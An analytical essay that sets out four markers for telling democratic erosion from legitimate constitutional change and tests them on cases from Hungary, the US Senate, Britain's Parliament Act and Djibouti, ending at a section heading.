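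In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt describe how southern Democrats afterwards drove black voters from the polls. In 1890 Republicans proposed a bill for federal supervision of elections in the South, but it failed in the Senate and the party largely gave up the cause. The two parties then had less to fear from each other, so they found it easier to compromise and to refrain from using their full powers. Levitsky and Ziblatt admire this restraint but argue that it rested to a considerable degree on racial exclusion. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which passed with votes from both parties, white southern conservatives gradually became Republicans, and the parties moved further apart.

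Levitsky and Ziblatt's account undermines the use of mid-twentieth-century Washington as a benchmark for healthy norms. Both parties could win national elections and both accepted the arrangement, but millions of people who would have objected could not vote against either party. Cooperation between parties still has value, and Levitsky and Ziblatt want to rebuild it on a fairer basis.

### Why the vote count can mislead

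A large majority does not prove that rival parties agreed. Djibouti's constitution barred anyone over 75 from running for president. This excluded President Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, who was 77 in October 2025 and had been in power since 1999. The National Assembly voted unanimously on October 26 to remove the age limit, and a second unanimous vote on November 2 confirmed the decision and made a referendum unnecessary. According to International IDEA's *Djibouti lifts presidential age limit, opening path to Guelleh’s sixth term* (2025), Guelleh's coalition dominates the legislature and opposition parties have little room to operate.

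The election that followed confirmed that the unanimous vote meant little. Reuters' *Djibouti president wins election with 97.8% of vote, state media says* (2026) reports that the two main opposition parties boycotted it. Guelleh's only opponent was a former member of the ruling party, according to Africanews' *Djibouti President Ismail Omar Guelleh reelected for a sixth term* (2026). A few dozen votes against the amendment would have been a healthier sign than none, because they would have shown that the assembly contained an opposition.

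Mexico's Congress was also unanimous in 1996, when it amended the constitution to free the electoral authority from government control. The opposition parties were strong enough to end the governing party's majority in the lower house a year later and to take the presidency from it in 2000. A unanimous vote can therefore be evidence for or against entrenchment, and an observer has to know which parties held seats to tell the difference.

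Many constitutions try to secure wide agreement by requiring two-thirds of the votes. Rogers and Bisarya point out in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding* that this is a poor proxy for consent across parties, because one party may hold two-thirds of the seats, as happened in Hungary. Where no party holds that many, a minority can use its veto to block fair changes or simply to make the government look incompetent.

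Some rules require votes from the opposition. Thailand's constitution, for example, requires the consent of 20 percent of opposition members for an amendment. This prevents a dominant party from supplying all the votes, but it still lets the opposition block amendments. Thailand's present constitution dates from military rule, so a requirement meant to protect the opposition also helps to preserve what the generals wrote.

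Rogers and Bisarya therefore suggest letting a government change the basic rules of democracy either with a share of the opposition's votes or by passing the change twice with an election in between. Sweden already amends its constitution the second way. An opposition could then delay a change and campaign against it but could not stop it forever, and voters would decide under the old rules. In a deadlock, an observer can also apply the timing test by asking whether the government is willing to wait for that election.

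### Dissent in the party that would gain

When a change would help one party, opposition from that party's own members is often stronger evidence of erosion than opposition from its rivals. These members share the government's goals, would benefit from the change themselves and usually know its purpose. They also risk their careers by objecting.

The American Supreme Court struck down several of Franklin Roosevelt's main economic laws in 1935 and 1936. In February 1937, having just won 46 of the 48 states, Roosevelt asked Congress for power to appoint an extra justice for each justice over 70 who did not retire, up to six. Six of the nine justices were over 70, so the Court could have grown to 15 at once. He first presented the plan as a way to help elderly judges with their workload, but few people believed him.

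Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate when Roosevelt proposed enlarging the Supreme Court, and Republicans mostly kept quiet and left the fight to them. Burton Wheeler, a Montana Democrat who had backed much of Roosevelt's program, led the opposition. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee recommended rejection by 10 votes to 8, and seven of the ten were Democrats. The majority warned in its report that the plan would subject the courts to the will of the president and Congress. In July the full Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed the proposal to enlarge the Court.

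The rebels were not all defending judicial independence. Some southern Democrats had turned against Roosevelt's program generally and welcomed a chance to defeat him. The plan had also become less urgent, because the Court had begun to uphold his laws that spring and one of its conservatives had announced his retirement. Even so, senators rejected new seats that they could expect a president of their own party to fill. Dixon and Landau judged the plan largely by Roosevelt's aims, but the senators also considered how a later president might use the precedent.

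In December 2025, Republicans in the Indiana Senate helped defeat a congressional map that would have favored their own party. American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census, but President Trump wanted Indiana to do it before the 2026 midterm elections, as part of a nationwide contest over maps. Ballotpedia's *Indiana Senate votes against new all-Republican congressional map* (2025) reports that the plan would have tilted the state's two Democratic seats toward the Republicans, who already held the other seven. The Indiana House passed it, but on December 11 the state Senate, where Republicans had 40 of the 50 seats, rejected it 31 to 19. All ten Democrats and 21 Republicans voted no, including the chamber's leader, Rodric Bray, and six other members of the Republican leadership, according to The Indiana Citizen's *Redistricting defeated* (2025).

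The Democrats' ten votes are weak evidence, since their party would have lost both its seats. The 21 Republican votes carry more weight because those senators took risks in casting them. The White House had pressed them for months, and the administration had reportedly linked the state's federal funding to the map. *Indiana GOP rejects Trump’s map in major blow to his gerrymandering push* (Wren, 2025) mentions threats on their lives. *Indiana Senate decisively votes down redistricting bill* (Indiana Capital Chronicle, 2025) adds that many Republicans were already promising to support challengers against them in the next primaries.

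However, the dissenters were not giving up their own seats, because the proposed map covered only congressional districts. Some may also have worried that spreading Republican voters across nine districts would put safe seats at risk in a bad year. Still, a majority of the Republican senators took a serious political risk to keep the existing map. Their willingness to take that risk also helps answer Jennings's question of whether the people concerned feel bound by a rule, which is usually hard for outsiders to judge.

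Politicians may oppose a change less on principle than because they would not share in the gain. In 2007 Venezuelan voters rejected President Hugo Chávez's proposal to let presidents run for reelection indefinitely. Riedl and colleagues attribute this partly to his failure to offer the same right to governors and mayors, which gave even his own local leaders little reason to bring out their voters. Two years later he included them and won. In Indonesia, the parties that governed with President Joko Widodo upheld the two-term limit when he tried to stay longer, because they did not want any one leader to rule indefinitely. Self-interested opposition still restrains a president, but it is weaker evidence about the merits of a change than opposition from politicians who give something up by dissenting.

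A lack of dissent within a party is informative only if its members are free to object. If the party's leader controls nominations, jobs and prosecutions, members will vote as he wishes, whatever they think.

### Whose support counts

The fourth marker is more reliable when limited to rival parties that could win power and expect to lose from the change. Their support is good evidence that the change is fair. An observer can judge whether a party could win power largely from its record, such as its share of recent national votes or the cities and regions it governs. Its expectations are harder to establish. An observer can compare what the party predicted before negotiations began with what it received for its votes, and should discount its consent heavily if it received safe seats or immunity for its leader.

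This test does not detect harm to citizens whom no party represents. When all the parties agree, it therefore helps to find out whom the change will harm and whether any party needs those people's votes.

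## Do the markers sort known cases correctly?

Each of the four markers misclassifies some cases when used alone. Rival parties supported California's protected districts, for instance, and opposed the Fifteenth Amendment, so judging by their support alone would misclassify both. Combining the markers might correct such errors, because the others may correctly classify a change that one misclassifies. The table shows the combined results for twelve changes from governments of the left and the right, including changes that lasted, changes that opponents later reversed and one that never passed.

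On each marker, a change scores 0 if the marker is absent, 1 if it is weakly or partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, so totals run from 0 to 8. The scores apply the markers as worded. They are informal judgments made for this exercise, not published ratings, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by a point. Each verdict gives what seems to be the most common view today, or "disputed" if informed people still disagree.

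| Change | Helps its makers | Weakens a check | Hard to undo | Rivals opposed | Total | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's constitution and election laws, 2011 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Erosion | One party wrote rules that magnified its victories and that only a two-thirds majority could change. |
| El Salvador's new judges and end of term limits, 2021–25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Erosion | The president's allies replaced the judges who could have stopped him from staying. |
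| Zimbabwe's seven-year terms, 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Erosion | The president and Parliament postponed their own next election. |
| Mexico's elected judges, 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Erosion | The governing coalition ended judges' terms early and screened most of the candidates to replace them. |
| Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, 1937 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Disputed | The plan would have given the president up to six new justices at once. |
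| Britain's Parliament Act, 1911 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Evolution | The Liberals ended the veto of a chamber that their opponents controlled. |
| US Senate rules on nominations, 2013, 2017 and 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Disputed | Each majority made it easier to confirm its own president's nominees. |
| Roosevelt's third term, 1940 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Disputed | He passed the customary limit, but only by winning an open election. |
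| Nicaragua's pact, 2000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Erosion | Two rival parties lowered the vote needed to win the presidency and gave the outgoing president immunity. |
| Israel's reasonableness law, 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Disputed | The law removed one of several grounds on which courts could overturn ministers' decisions. |
| Twenty-Second Amendment, 1951 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Evolution | Congress and the states limited future presidents of either party. |
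| Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act, 2011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Evolution | The coalition made a full term likelier but gave up the prime minister's choice of election date. |

The totals sort the extreme cases well. The four highest scores all belong to changes that most observers call erosion, and the two lowest belong to harmless ones. The totals are much less reliable in the middle of the table. The Parliament Act, which few people now regret, scores higher than the Nicaraguan pact that helped end democracy there. The Fifteenth Amendment would also score 5, although it weakened no check.

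### The Parliament Act 1911

By custom, the House of Lords did not reject budgets, but in November 1909 its Conservative majority rejected a Liberal budget that taxed land and high incomes. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*, two general elections followed in 1910, both dominated by the future of the Lords. The Liberals stayed in government each time with the support of Labour and Irish nationalist members. The Lords accepted the Parliament Bill by 131 votes to 114 in August 1911, under the threat that the King would create enough new Liberal peers to outvote them.

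Under the Act, the Lords could delay bills on taxes and spending for only a month. They could delay most other bills for about two years, after which the Commons could pass them alone.

An observer who applied the markers in 1911 would have had reason to worry. The Liberals gained the power to pass laws that the Lords had blocked, such as self-government for Ireland. The Lords, which could overrule the government, lost much of their power, and the main opposition party fought the change until it passed. Only the third marker was reassuring, since a later Conservative majority could have restored the veto by an ordinary act.

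But the House of Lords had mainly restrained the Liberals, because its permanent Conservative majority usually let Conservative governments pass their laws. Voters could remove a Liberal government but not that majority, so weakening the Lords made elections matter more.

The Liberals also gave something up. Section 7 of the *Parliament Act 1911* cut the maximum life of a Parliament from seven years to five, so they had to face the voters sooner. This partly reversed the extension that members had voted themselves in 1716. According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a guide by a British research charity, the Commons cannot use the Act to extend a Parliament beyond five years without the consent of the Lords, who therefore kept a full veto over the kind of law that a self-entrenching government would most want.

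A Labour government later used the Act to amend the Act itself. The *Parliament Act 1949*, passed without the Lords' consent, cut the delay from two years to one. A government might use the same procedure to remove the ban on longer parliaments, and then postpone an election. In 2005 Britain's highest court upheld the 1949 Act, but most of the judges who discussed doing this in two steps thought it would be unlawful.

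The Hansard Society counts only seven laws, other than money bills, that the Commons has passed over the Lords' opposition since 1911. One was the War Crimes Act 1991, passed under a Conservative government, so both main parties have used the power that the Liberals created.

### The third term and the Twenty-Second Amendment

When Franklin Roosevelt sought a third term in 1940, the first marker was present, because breaking the two-term custom let him keep his job. The fourth was present too. His Republican opponent, Wendell Willkie, campaigned against the third term and, as Chafetz and Pozen note, insisted that the custom would be "dead forever" if Roosevelt won. But Roosevelt changed no law, and no court, newspaper or election office lost any power. He won 38 of the 48 states in an election he could have lost.

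Scoring a single event may still understate the effect of a long presidency. The Senate had refused to let Roosevelt enlarge the Supreme Court in 1937, but by the time he died in April 1945, he had appointed seven of its nine justices to fill ordinary vacancies. Each appointment was lawful and unremarkable, but together they gave him more influence over the Court than a president who left after eight years would normally have had. The second marker does not capture this influence because no single decision weakened the Court.

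Republicans won control of Congress in 1946 and quickly proposed a constitutional amendment to limit presidents to two elected terms. Some Democrats, many of them southerners, voted for it too. Some of its supporters undoubtedly wanted to rebuke Roosevelt. The states finished ratifying it in February 1951.

The Twenty-Second Amendment exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it. An exemption for the incumbent is usually a bad sign in a term limit, but here the president's opponents wrote it. If they had left it out, they would have used the constitution to keep a particular rival out of the next race. Truman briefly considered running again in 1952 and then withdrew.

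The exemption also meant that the amendment would first restrict a later president, whose party nobody in 1947 could know. The first president it kept from seeking a third term was Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican. The amendment therefore works much like Vermeule's veil rules. Permanence is the only marker it triggers at full strength, and it makes permanent a limit on officeholders.

### Nominations in the US Senate

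The Senate confirms presidential nominees by simple majority. But until 2013, ending debate on a nomination took 60 votes, so 41 senators could block a confirmation vote. On November 21, 2013, the Democratic majority lowered the requirement for ending debate to a simple majority for every nomination except those to the Supreme Court.

The Senate made the change in an odd way. Majority Leader Harry Reid asserted that the existing rule already allowed a simple majority to end debate. The presiding officer, relying on the text, ruled that it did not. Then 52 senators voted to overturn that ruling, which set a binding precedent. *Majority Cloture for Nominations*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the text of the rule still required 60 votes. All 45 Republicans and three Democrats voted against the change.

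Republicans used the same method for Supreme Court nominations on April 6, 2017, again by 52 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Proceedings Establishing Majority Cloture for Supreme Court Nominations* (2017). The Senate confirmed Neil Gorsuch the next day by 54 votes to 45.

In September 2025 Republicans went further by allowing a majority to confirm dozens or even hundreds of nominees together. Previously the Senate could vote on a group only if no senator objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) explains that the new procedure excludes federal judges with life tenure and 21 of the most senior executive posts, such as the secretary of state. The first group had 48 nominees. According to the Senate Republican Leader (2025), the next group made up 36 percent of the 298 civilian nominees confirmed by October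 7.

Each majority blamed obstruction by the other side. A Democratic senator who had reluctantly backed the 2013 change said in the Congressional Record (2017) that Republicans had forced more votes to end debate under President Obama than under all earlier presidents combined. In 2025, Republicans could point out that the Senate had confirmed no nominee that year without a recorded vote. Delay had also grown under both parties. OPB's *Senate Republicans turn to ‘nuclear option’ to speed confirmation of Trump nominees* (2025) reports that the average confirmation took 49 days six administrations ago and now takes 193.

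The earlier changes probably contributed to the later ones. A minority that could no longer block nominees could still delay them by demanding a recorded vote on each. Before 2013 the Senate confirmed the vast majority of nominees without a recorded vote, but the Congressional Research Service found that the share confirmed this way had fallen to 37 percent by 2023–24. The delay became the main argument for voting on nominees in groups.

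The Democrats' 2013 change and the Republicans' 2017 change score the same on the markers. In both years, the majority helped its own president and took a blocking power from the minority over its objections. A later majority could restore the 60-vote requirement at any time, but it could not remove the judges confirmed in the meantime, who serve for life. The 2025 change would score 4 by itself instead of 5 because it does not cover judges with life tenure.

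Control of the Senate is about to change hands, which shows how little these rules protect the party that makes them. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats from January 2027 (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). They can then keep, use or abolish the 2025 procedure. Republicans are meanwhile trying to confirm a package of 103 nominees before they lose their majority (Neenan 2026, *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees*).

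The Senate can also still restrain a president from the majority's own party. In November 2026 two Republican senators, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis, privately said they would oppose President Trump's choice for a federal appeals court. Boston 25 News' *White House faces unusual obstacle on confirming Trump judges* reports that the White House withdrew the nomination. But this restraint depends on a few senators defying their party, whereas the old rule gave the opposition its own veto.

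Ending debate on ordinary legislation in the Senate still takes 60 votes. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) describes how Trump wanted Senate Republicans to abolish that requirement and pass a voter identification bill. Majority Leader John Thune resisted, according to Cole's *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. Democrats are now divided over whether to change the rule themselves. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) points out that Trump's veto could keep any change from having much effect until 2029. The next two years are therefore a comparatively good time for reform, because neither party can know who will control the White House and Congress when it begins to matter.

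### Which markers fail, and which work together

The first marker is too sensitive if it counts every benefit, because eleven of the twelve changes helped their makers at least a little. If it counts only a clear benefit (a score of 2), it picks out four of the five eroding changes, missing Mexico's, and none of the three harmless ones.

The second marker detects all five eroding changes, but it gives the Parliament Act the highest possible score because it counts any weakening of an institution as a loss, no matter whom the institution served. The third marker wrongly flags the Twenty-Second Amendment and does not flag the Israeli law, which a simple majority could have repealed at any time.

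The fourth marker barely separates the cases, because rivals clearly opposed nine of the twelve changes. It also wrongly flags the Parliament Act and misses the Nicaraguan pact.

The best combination uses the first two markers together, in a narrower form. A change is most suspect if it helps its makers stay in power and also weakens something that voters need in order to replace them. All five eroding changes meet this test. Mexico's meets it because the old Supreme Court had protected the independence of the electoral authority, and Nicaragua's because the new threshold let Daniel Ortega win with 38 percent of the vote. None of the three harmless changes meets it. Roosevelt's third term doesn't either, because he didn't interfere with the election itself. The 1937 court plan and the Israeli law remain hard to classify, which is to be expected because informed people disagree about them.

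That result overstates how well the combination works, because the combination was derived from these same twelve cases. A British law from the Second World War provides a fresh test. By the autumn of 1940, the House of Commons elected in 1935 had almost reached its five-year limit. The *Prolongation of Parliament Act* (1940), which became law on November 6, extended that limit to six years. Members of Parliament had postponed their own election, as Zimbabwe's would in 2026.

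The narrower combination immediately flags the British law, although hardly anyone regards it as erosion. Conservatives, Labour and Liberals were governing together, and German aircraft were bombing London almost every night. The rival parties' support is only slightly reassuring, because Labour's members also gained an extra year in their seats. The time limit is better evidence that the law was not erosion. The Act applied only to that Parliament and added only a year, so the government had to request another extension each year until the war in Europe ended. Voters then removed Winston Churchill's Conservatives in July 1945.

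This suggests using the markers in sequence instead of adding them up. The first two identify changes that deserve investigation. An observer can then ask whether each change expires or would be easy to reverse, and whether rivals agreed to it even though they expected to lose from it.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good test will produce many false alarms if erosion is rare. Suppose a country's governments make 100 changes to constitutional norms over several decades, and 10 of them are erosion. A test catches 8 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 18 of the 90 legitimate changes.

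| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroding changes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate changes | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The test classifies 80 percent of the changes in each group correctly, but only 8 of the 26 changes it flags, or 31 percent, are flagged correctly. False positives outnumber true ones because there are nine times as many legitimate changes. The test is more reliable when it doesn't flag a change, since 72 of the 74 unflagged changes, or 97 percent, are legitimate.

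A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more erosion. If it flagged 6 of the 10 eroding changes and 3 of the legitimate ones, two-thirds of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 4 eroding changes instead of 2. The better test depends on how people respond to an alarm. If an alarm only prompts someone to read the bill carefully, a false one does little harm. But a court or foreign government that acts on a false alarm can do serious harm.

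The share of changes that are erosion also varies between countries and periods. In a country whose government has already taken over the courts, perhaps 50 of the next 100 changes will be erosion. The original test would then flag 40 of them and 10 of the legitimate ones, so 80 percent of the changes it flagged would be erosion. This variation justifies treating similar laws differently in El Salvador and Sweden. It also allows bias, because people who already think the other party is dangerous will assume a higher share and find their suspicion confirmed.

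Five of the twelve cases in the first table are erosion, but we can't estimate the true share of erosion cases from them, because those five were included for being famous and useful for testing.

### Why adding up the markers misleads

The four markers often have a common cause, so a total of 8 may not represent four separate pieces of evidence. A party with two-thirds of the seats can often amend the constitution alone. It can then favor itself, replace judges, make its changes hard to repeal and ignore its rivals. In Hungary, El Salvador and Mexico, much of the high score reflects the size of the governing majority, which the total counts several times.

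To see how much this can matter, suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes erode a norm and the rest are legitimate. Suppose also that each marker appears in 80 percent of the eroding changes and 40 percent of the legitimate ones.

If the markers appear independently of one another, all four will be present in about 41 of the eroding changes (0.8⁴ × 100) and about 23 of the legitimate ones, so a change with all four is erosion about 64 percent of the time. If instead the markers always appear together, because a dominant majority produces all of them, the second, third and fourth add no information to the first. All four will then be present in 80 eroding changes and 360 legitimate ones, and a change with all four is erosion about 18 percent of the time.

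Real markers fall between these extremes. An observer can allow for the overlap by asking how much evidence each marker adds once the others are known. If a party with three-quarters of the seats passes a constitutional amendment without opposition votes, the lack of those votes adds little, because the party didn't need them. A rebellion by the party's own members, like the Democrats' in 1937, adds much more.

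### How to test the markers without circular reasoning

People call a change erosion largely because it weakened courts or elections, which is also what the second marker tests for. Some agreement between that marker and the verdicts in the table is therefore guaranteed by definition.

Replacing these verdicts with scores from a democracy index does not solve the problem. V-Dem's liberal democracy index counts checks on the executive, so a government that dismisses senior judges will probably lower its score by that act alone. A researcher who finds that dismissing judges predicts a lower score has therefore learned very little. The experts who supply the ratings also read the same news and scholarship as everyone else.

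Historical verdicts have a similar weakness. Roosevelt's third term counts as the destruction of a norm because, as Chafetz and Pozen observe, a consensus has formed around that description. If Americans had instead agreed that he made an emergency exception, a test that flagged the third term would now look mistaken.

One remedy is to judge the markers by later outcomes that do not depend on expert opinion, such as how often incumbents lose elections or whether opposition candidates go to prison. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng took this approach to democratic decline in general. In 2024 they reported that expert ratings showed a worldwide decline over the previous decade, but objective indicators showed little sign of one. Critics replied that modern autocrats avoid the crude abuses that such indicators record. Both sides could be partly right, and their disagreement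 shows that the result can depend on the choice of measure.

In a fairer test, the people scoring the markers would also not know what happened next. Researchers could give them documents from the time of each change, with the names of countries and parties removed. Other researchers could record whether the government later lost power, jailed its rivals or postponed an election. Some cases would still be hard to grade, because the result could depend on when researchers checked it. Hungary's governing party, for example, won three more elections after it rewrote the rules in 2011, then lost heavily in 2026. The warning would count as correct if researchers checked after ten years, but might not if they checked after fifteen.

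## How should measures against a rival's entrenchment be judged?

When Fidesz lost Hungary's election in April 2026, Tisza, the party of the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, won enough seats in parliament to amend the constitution on its own. By September it had barred Viktor Orbán from leading another government, cut short the president's term and removed a third of the judges on the Constitutional Court. The president and the judges had come to office under Fidesz, many of them with terms that would outlast its time in government, so leaving them all in place would have let a defeated party keep much of its power. Restoration, meaning a new government's measures to undo its predecessor's entrenchment, often requires the same acts as entrenchment did, so the markers of erosion tend to appear in both.

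### Hardball and reforms that reduce it

Mark Tushnet, the critic of Dixon and Landau's account of abuse, had earlier named a wider class of such conduct in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004). The term means lawful conduct that breaks with settled practice to gain a lasting political advantage. Tushnet thought politicians play hardball when they believe losing would do them serious and lasting harm. One of his examples was the Republican effort to redraw Texas's congressional districts in 2003, which was legal but came years before the next census.

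*Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), by Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen, distinguishes hardball from "anti-hardball", meaning reforms that reduce the scope for hardball. A party that answers a gerrymander with one of its own is playing hardball. Handing the drawing of districts to an independent commission is anti-hardball, because neither party can then use the maps against the other. Fishkin and Pozen also argue that Republicans have played hardball more often and more aggressively than Democrats since the mid-1990s, a claim the legal scholar David Bernstein disputes. The distinction is useful whoever is right, because it depends on what a measure lets both parties do next, not on which party behaved worse before.

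A single measure can be both hardball and anti-hardball. For example, a majority might use hardball to pass an anti-hardball reform, such as forcing a redistricting commission on an unwilling opposition. Much of what Tisza did in 2026 was mixed in this way.

### How Fidesz used two-thirds of the seats

Both parties owed their power to amend the constitution to an election system that greatly rewards the winner. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) compares the last two elections.

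| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats | Main rival | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 67.8% | Opposition coalition | 37% | 28% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 70% | Fidesz | 38% | 26% |

A proportional system would have left both winners well short of the two-thirds they needed to change the constitution on their own. Tisza can reply that turnout was 79 percent and that no party in democratic Hungary had ever won so many votes, but 46 percent of voters still chose someone else.

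Fidesz first won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, and the next year it adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without the opposition. It then extended the range of laws that only a two-thirds majority can change. These laws cover about 35 areas, including parts of tax and family policy, according to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026). A later government with 55 percent of the seats could not have changed them.

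Long terms protected Fidesz's appointees too. Constitutional Court judges served 12 years, and the heads of the Supreme Court and the court administration served nine. Fidesz's allies on the Budget Council and in the presidency could have forced a new election on a newly elected government, because the Council could veto the state budget and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not passed a budget by the end of March.

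Fidesz also took control of how parliament picks Constitutional Court judges. Until 2010 a committee representing every parliamentary group nominated them, so the parties usually had to compromise. Fidesz then gained a two-thirds majority on the committee and could ignore its rivals. A small opposition party did back four of the judges chosen in 2016, according to Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság*.

In 2011 Fidesz lowered judges' retirement age to 62, which forced out many senior judges, and the European Union's top court found this unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) adds that Fidesz later lifted the age limit for the Constitutional Court so that five judges it favored could stay. Concern about judges' age cannot explain both changes. András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court, lost his post three years before his term ended. According to AP (2026), the European Court of Human Rights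 found that his dismissal was linked to his criticism of the government's judicial reforms.

### What Tisza changed in 2026

The Sixteenth Amendment, which parliament passed on June 15, 2026, limits prime ministers to eight years in total. Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhatodik módosítása* (2026) counts all service since May 2, 1990, and requires a prime minister who reaches eight years to leave office. Orbán has served about 20 years. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026) reports that the limit now excludes only him, and that Magyar can serve until 2034 at the latest. The vote was 135 to 50, with six abstentions. Magyar had promised the limit during the campaign, but two Tisza members introduced the amendment without public consultation.

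The Seventeenth Amendment followed on July 13 and ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz's majority had elected in 2024. Parliament could then choose a successor to serve until a new constitution takes effect, or for five years at most. Sulyok signed the amendment on July 18 because he saw no legal way to stop it, according to Cicero's *Demokratisch bedenklich*. In August parliament elected Baka, the judge whom Fidesz had removed, by 140 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the vote.

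The amendment also restored an earlier age limit of 70 for the Constitutional Court and applied it to sitting judges. Four of the 15 judges, including the court's president, had to leave on September 1. A fifth, Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat in July. Constitutional judges must be eligible to stand for parliament, and the same amendment had made Hende ineligible because of his long service there.

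That restriction, as adopted in Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), bars anyone from standing for parliament who has already served at least 12 years in total or won a seat at three or more elections. Many summaries mention only the 12-year limit. Someone elected in 2018, 2022 and 2026 could not stand again even if parliament dissolved in 2028, when they would have served only ten years. Past service counts, but present members keep their seats until the next election. According to Gizińska, 22 of Fidesz's 52 members will be unable to run. A Tisza member who first entered parliament in 2026 could normally stand in 2030 and 2034, and would be barred only in 2038.

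Tisza gave up power in other parts of the amendment. Constitutional judges now choose their own president, and they regained the right to review laws on taxes and public finances. New judges will serve nine years instead of 12 and cannot serve again. Fewer subjects require a two-thirds vote, and the Budget Council lost its veto. A future Fidesz government with an ordinary majority would benefit from the last two changes as much as Tisza would.

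### The four markers applied to both governments

| Marker | Fidesz, 2010–2026 | Tisza, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helps its makers | Clearly. Election rules magnified its victories, and its appointees could obstruct a successor. | Partly. Its leading opponent and many other experienced rivals cannot stand, though the same limits will reach its own politicians later. |
| Weakens a check | Clearly. It filled the courts and other supervisory bodies with its own choices. | Partly. It removed a president and five constitutional judges but gave the court wider powers. |
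| Hard to undo | Clearly. Repealing much of its program took two-thirds of parliament. | Partly. The new limits are in the constitution, but fewer ordinary policies now need two-thirds. |
| Rivals opposed | Yes. | Yes. Fidesz voted against the first amendment and campaigned against the second. |

On the earlier scale of 0 to 8, Fidesz's constitution and election laws scored 8. Tisza's two amendments would score about 5, level with Britain's Parliament Act. That gap shows that the two governments have not done the same thing, but the total doesn't show how much the individual provisions differ. Letting judges elect their own president is hard to object to. Barring 22 opposition members is the kind of change the first two markers should identify, since it helps those making it and narrows the choice for voters who want to replace them.

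Replacing the judges falls in between. Népszava reports that Tisza kept the nomination system Fidesz had used. Tisza's majority rejected the candidates of Mi Hazánk, a small far-right party, and on September 15 it elected five of its own by 137 votes to 6, with Fidesz refusing to take part. One of the five seats was due to fall vacant in November anyway. Including Hende's replacement, Tisza has now chosen six of the 15 judges without a rival's support. The judges may be excellent, but the next two-thirds majority will inherit the same method of choosing judges.

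### Was it right to remove the president?

In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog two days after the vote, the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski calls Sulyok's removal extraordinary but justified as one step in a temporary effort to restore the rule of law. In 2025 Sulyok had signed, without comment, an amendment that let ministers suspend some people's citizenship and helped lay the basis for banning the Budapest Pride march. He objected to constitutional change only when his own job was at stake. Chronowski also notes that Fidesz had written similar provisions about named offices into the constitution, and that nothing barred parliament from electing Sulyok again.

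The argument about Sulyok's record is serious, but the others are weaker. Fidesz's provisions were among those that European courts condemned, so they are a poor precedent for a government that wants to restore the rule of law. Since Tisza wanted Sulyok gone, his right to be nominated again had no practical value. Tisza elected Chronowski to the Constitutional Court in September, so she should not count as a disinterested source, though her election does not refute her article.

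Tímea Drinóczi, another Hungarian constitutional scholar, partly supports Tisza. In *Term Limits for the Prime Minister* (2026), she argues that counting Orbán's past service does not punish him for it, so the limit is not retroactive in the sense that matters. She doubts that the limit will achieve much, because Orbán's power came from a loyal two-thirds majority rather than from repeated re-election itself. She also warns that a two-thirds vote does not legitimize a constitutional change without public debate and a real chance for the opposition to take part.

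Drinóczi's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* judges removals by how far an official could obstruct reform and how much they contributed to the earlier damage. Hungary's constitutional judges could annul the new government's laws, and their rulings had helped Fidesz, so she thinks removing them may be justified after an assessment of each judge. She finds President Sulyok's removal hard to justify, because a Hungarian president can delay a law or send it to the court but cannot block it for good. That seems right, because the new government could have outvoted him, and he would have had even less power to obstruct once it had changed the court. In Poland, by contrast, the president's vetoes have stopped the main court reforms.

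Sulyok makes a different argument to the Venice Commission in his *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (2026). He points out that parliament had elected him under rules essentially unchanged since 1990, and that nobody had shown he broke the law. The constitution already provided for impeachment. If a majority can dismiss a president for being unpopular, he argues, later presidents will hesitate to send the majority's laws to the court. About 70 percent of Hungarians wanted Sulyok to go, but an independent office is of little use if its holder has to stay popular with the government's voters.

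In an interview with Infostart, Fidesz member of parliament Balázs Hidvéghi called the amendments personal, retroactive and an act of political revenge. He said Tisza had to change the constitution because it had no lawful ground for removing Sulyok. Fidesz's treatment of Baka makes it a poor advocate for fixed terms and gives reason to doubt its sincerity, but doesn't answer its objections to the amendments.

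### Critics who had also opposed Orbán

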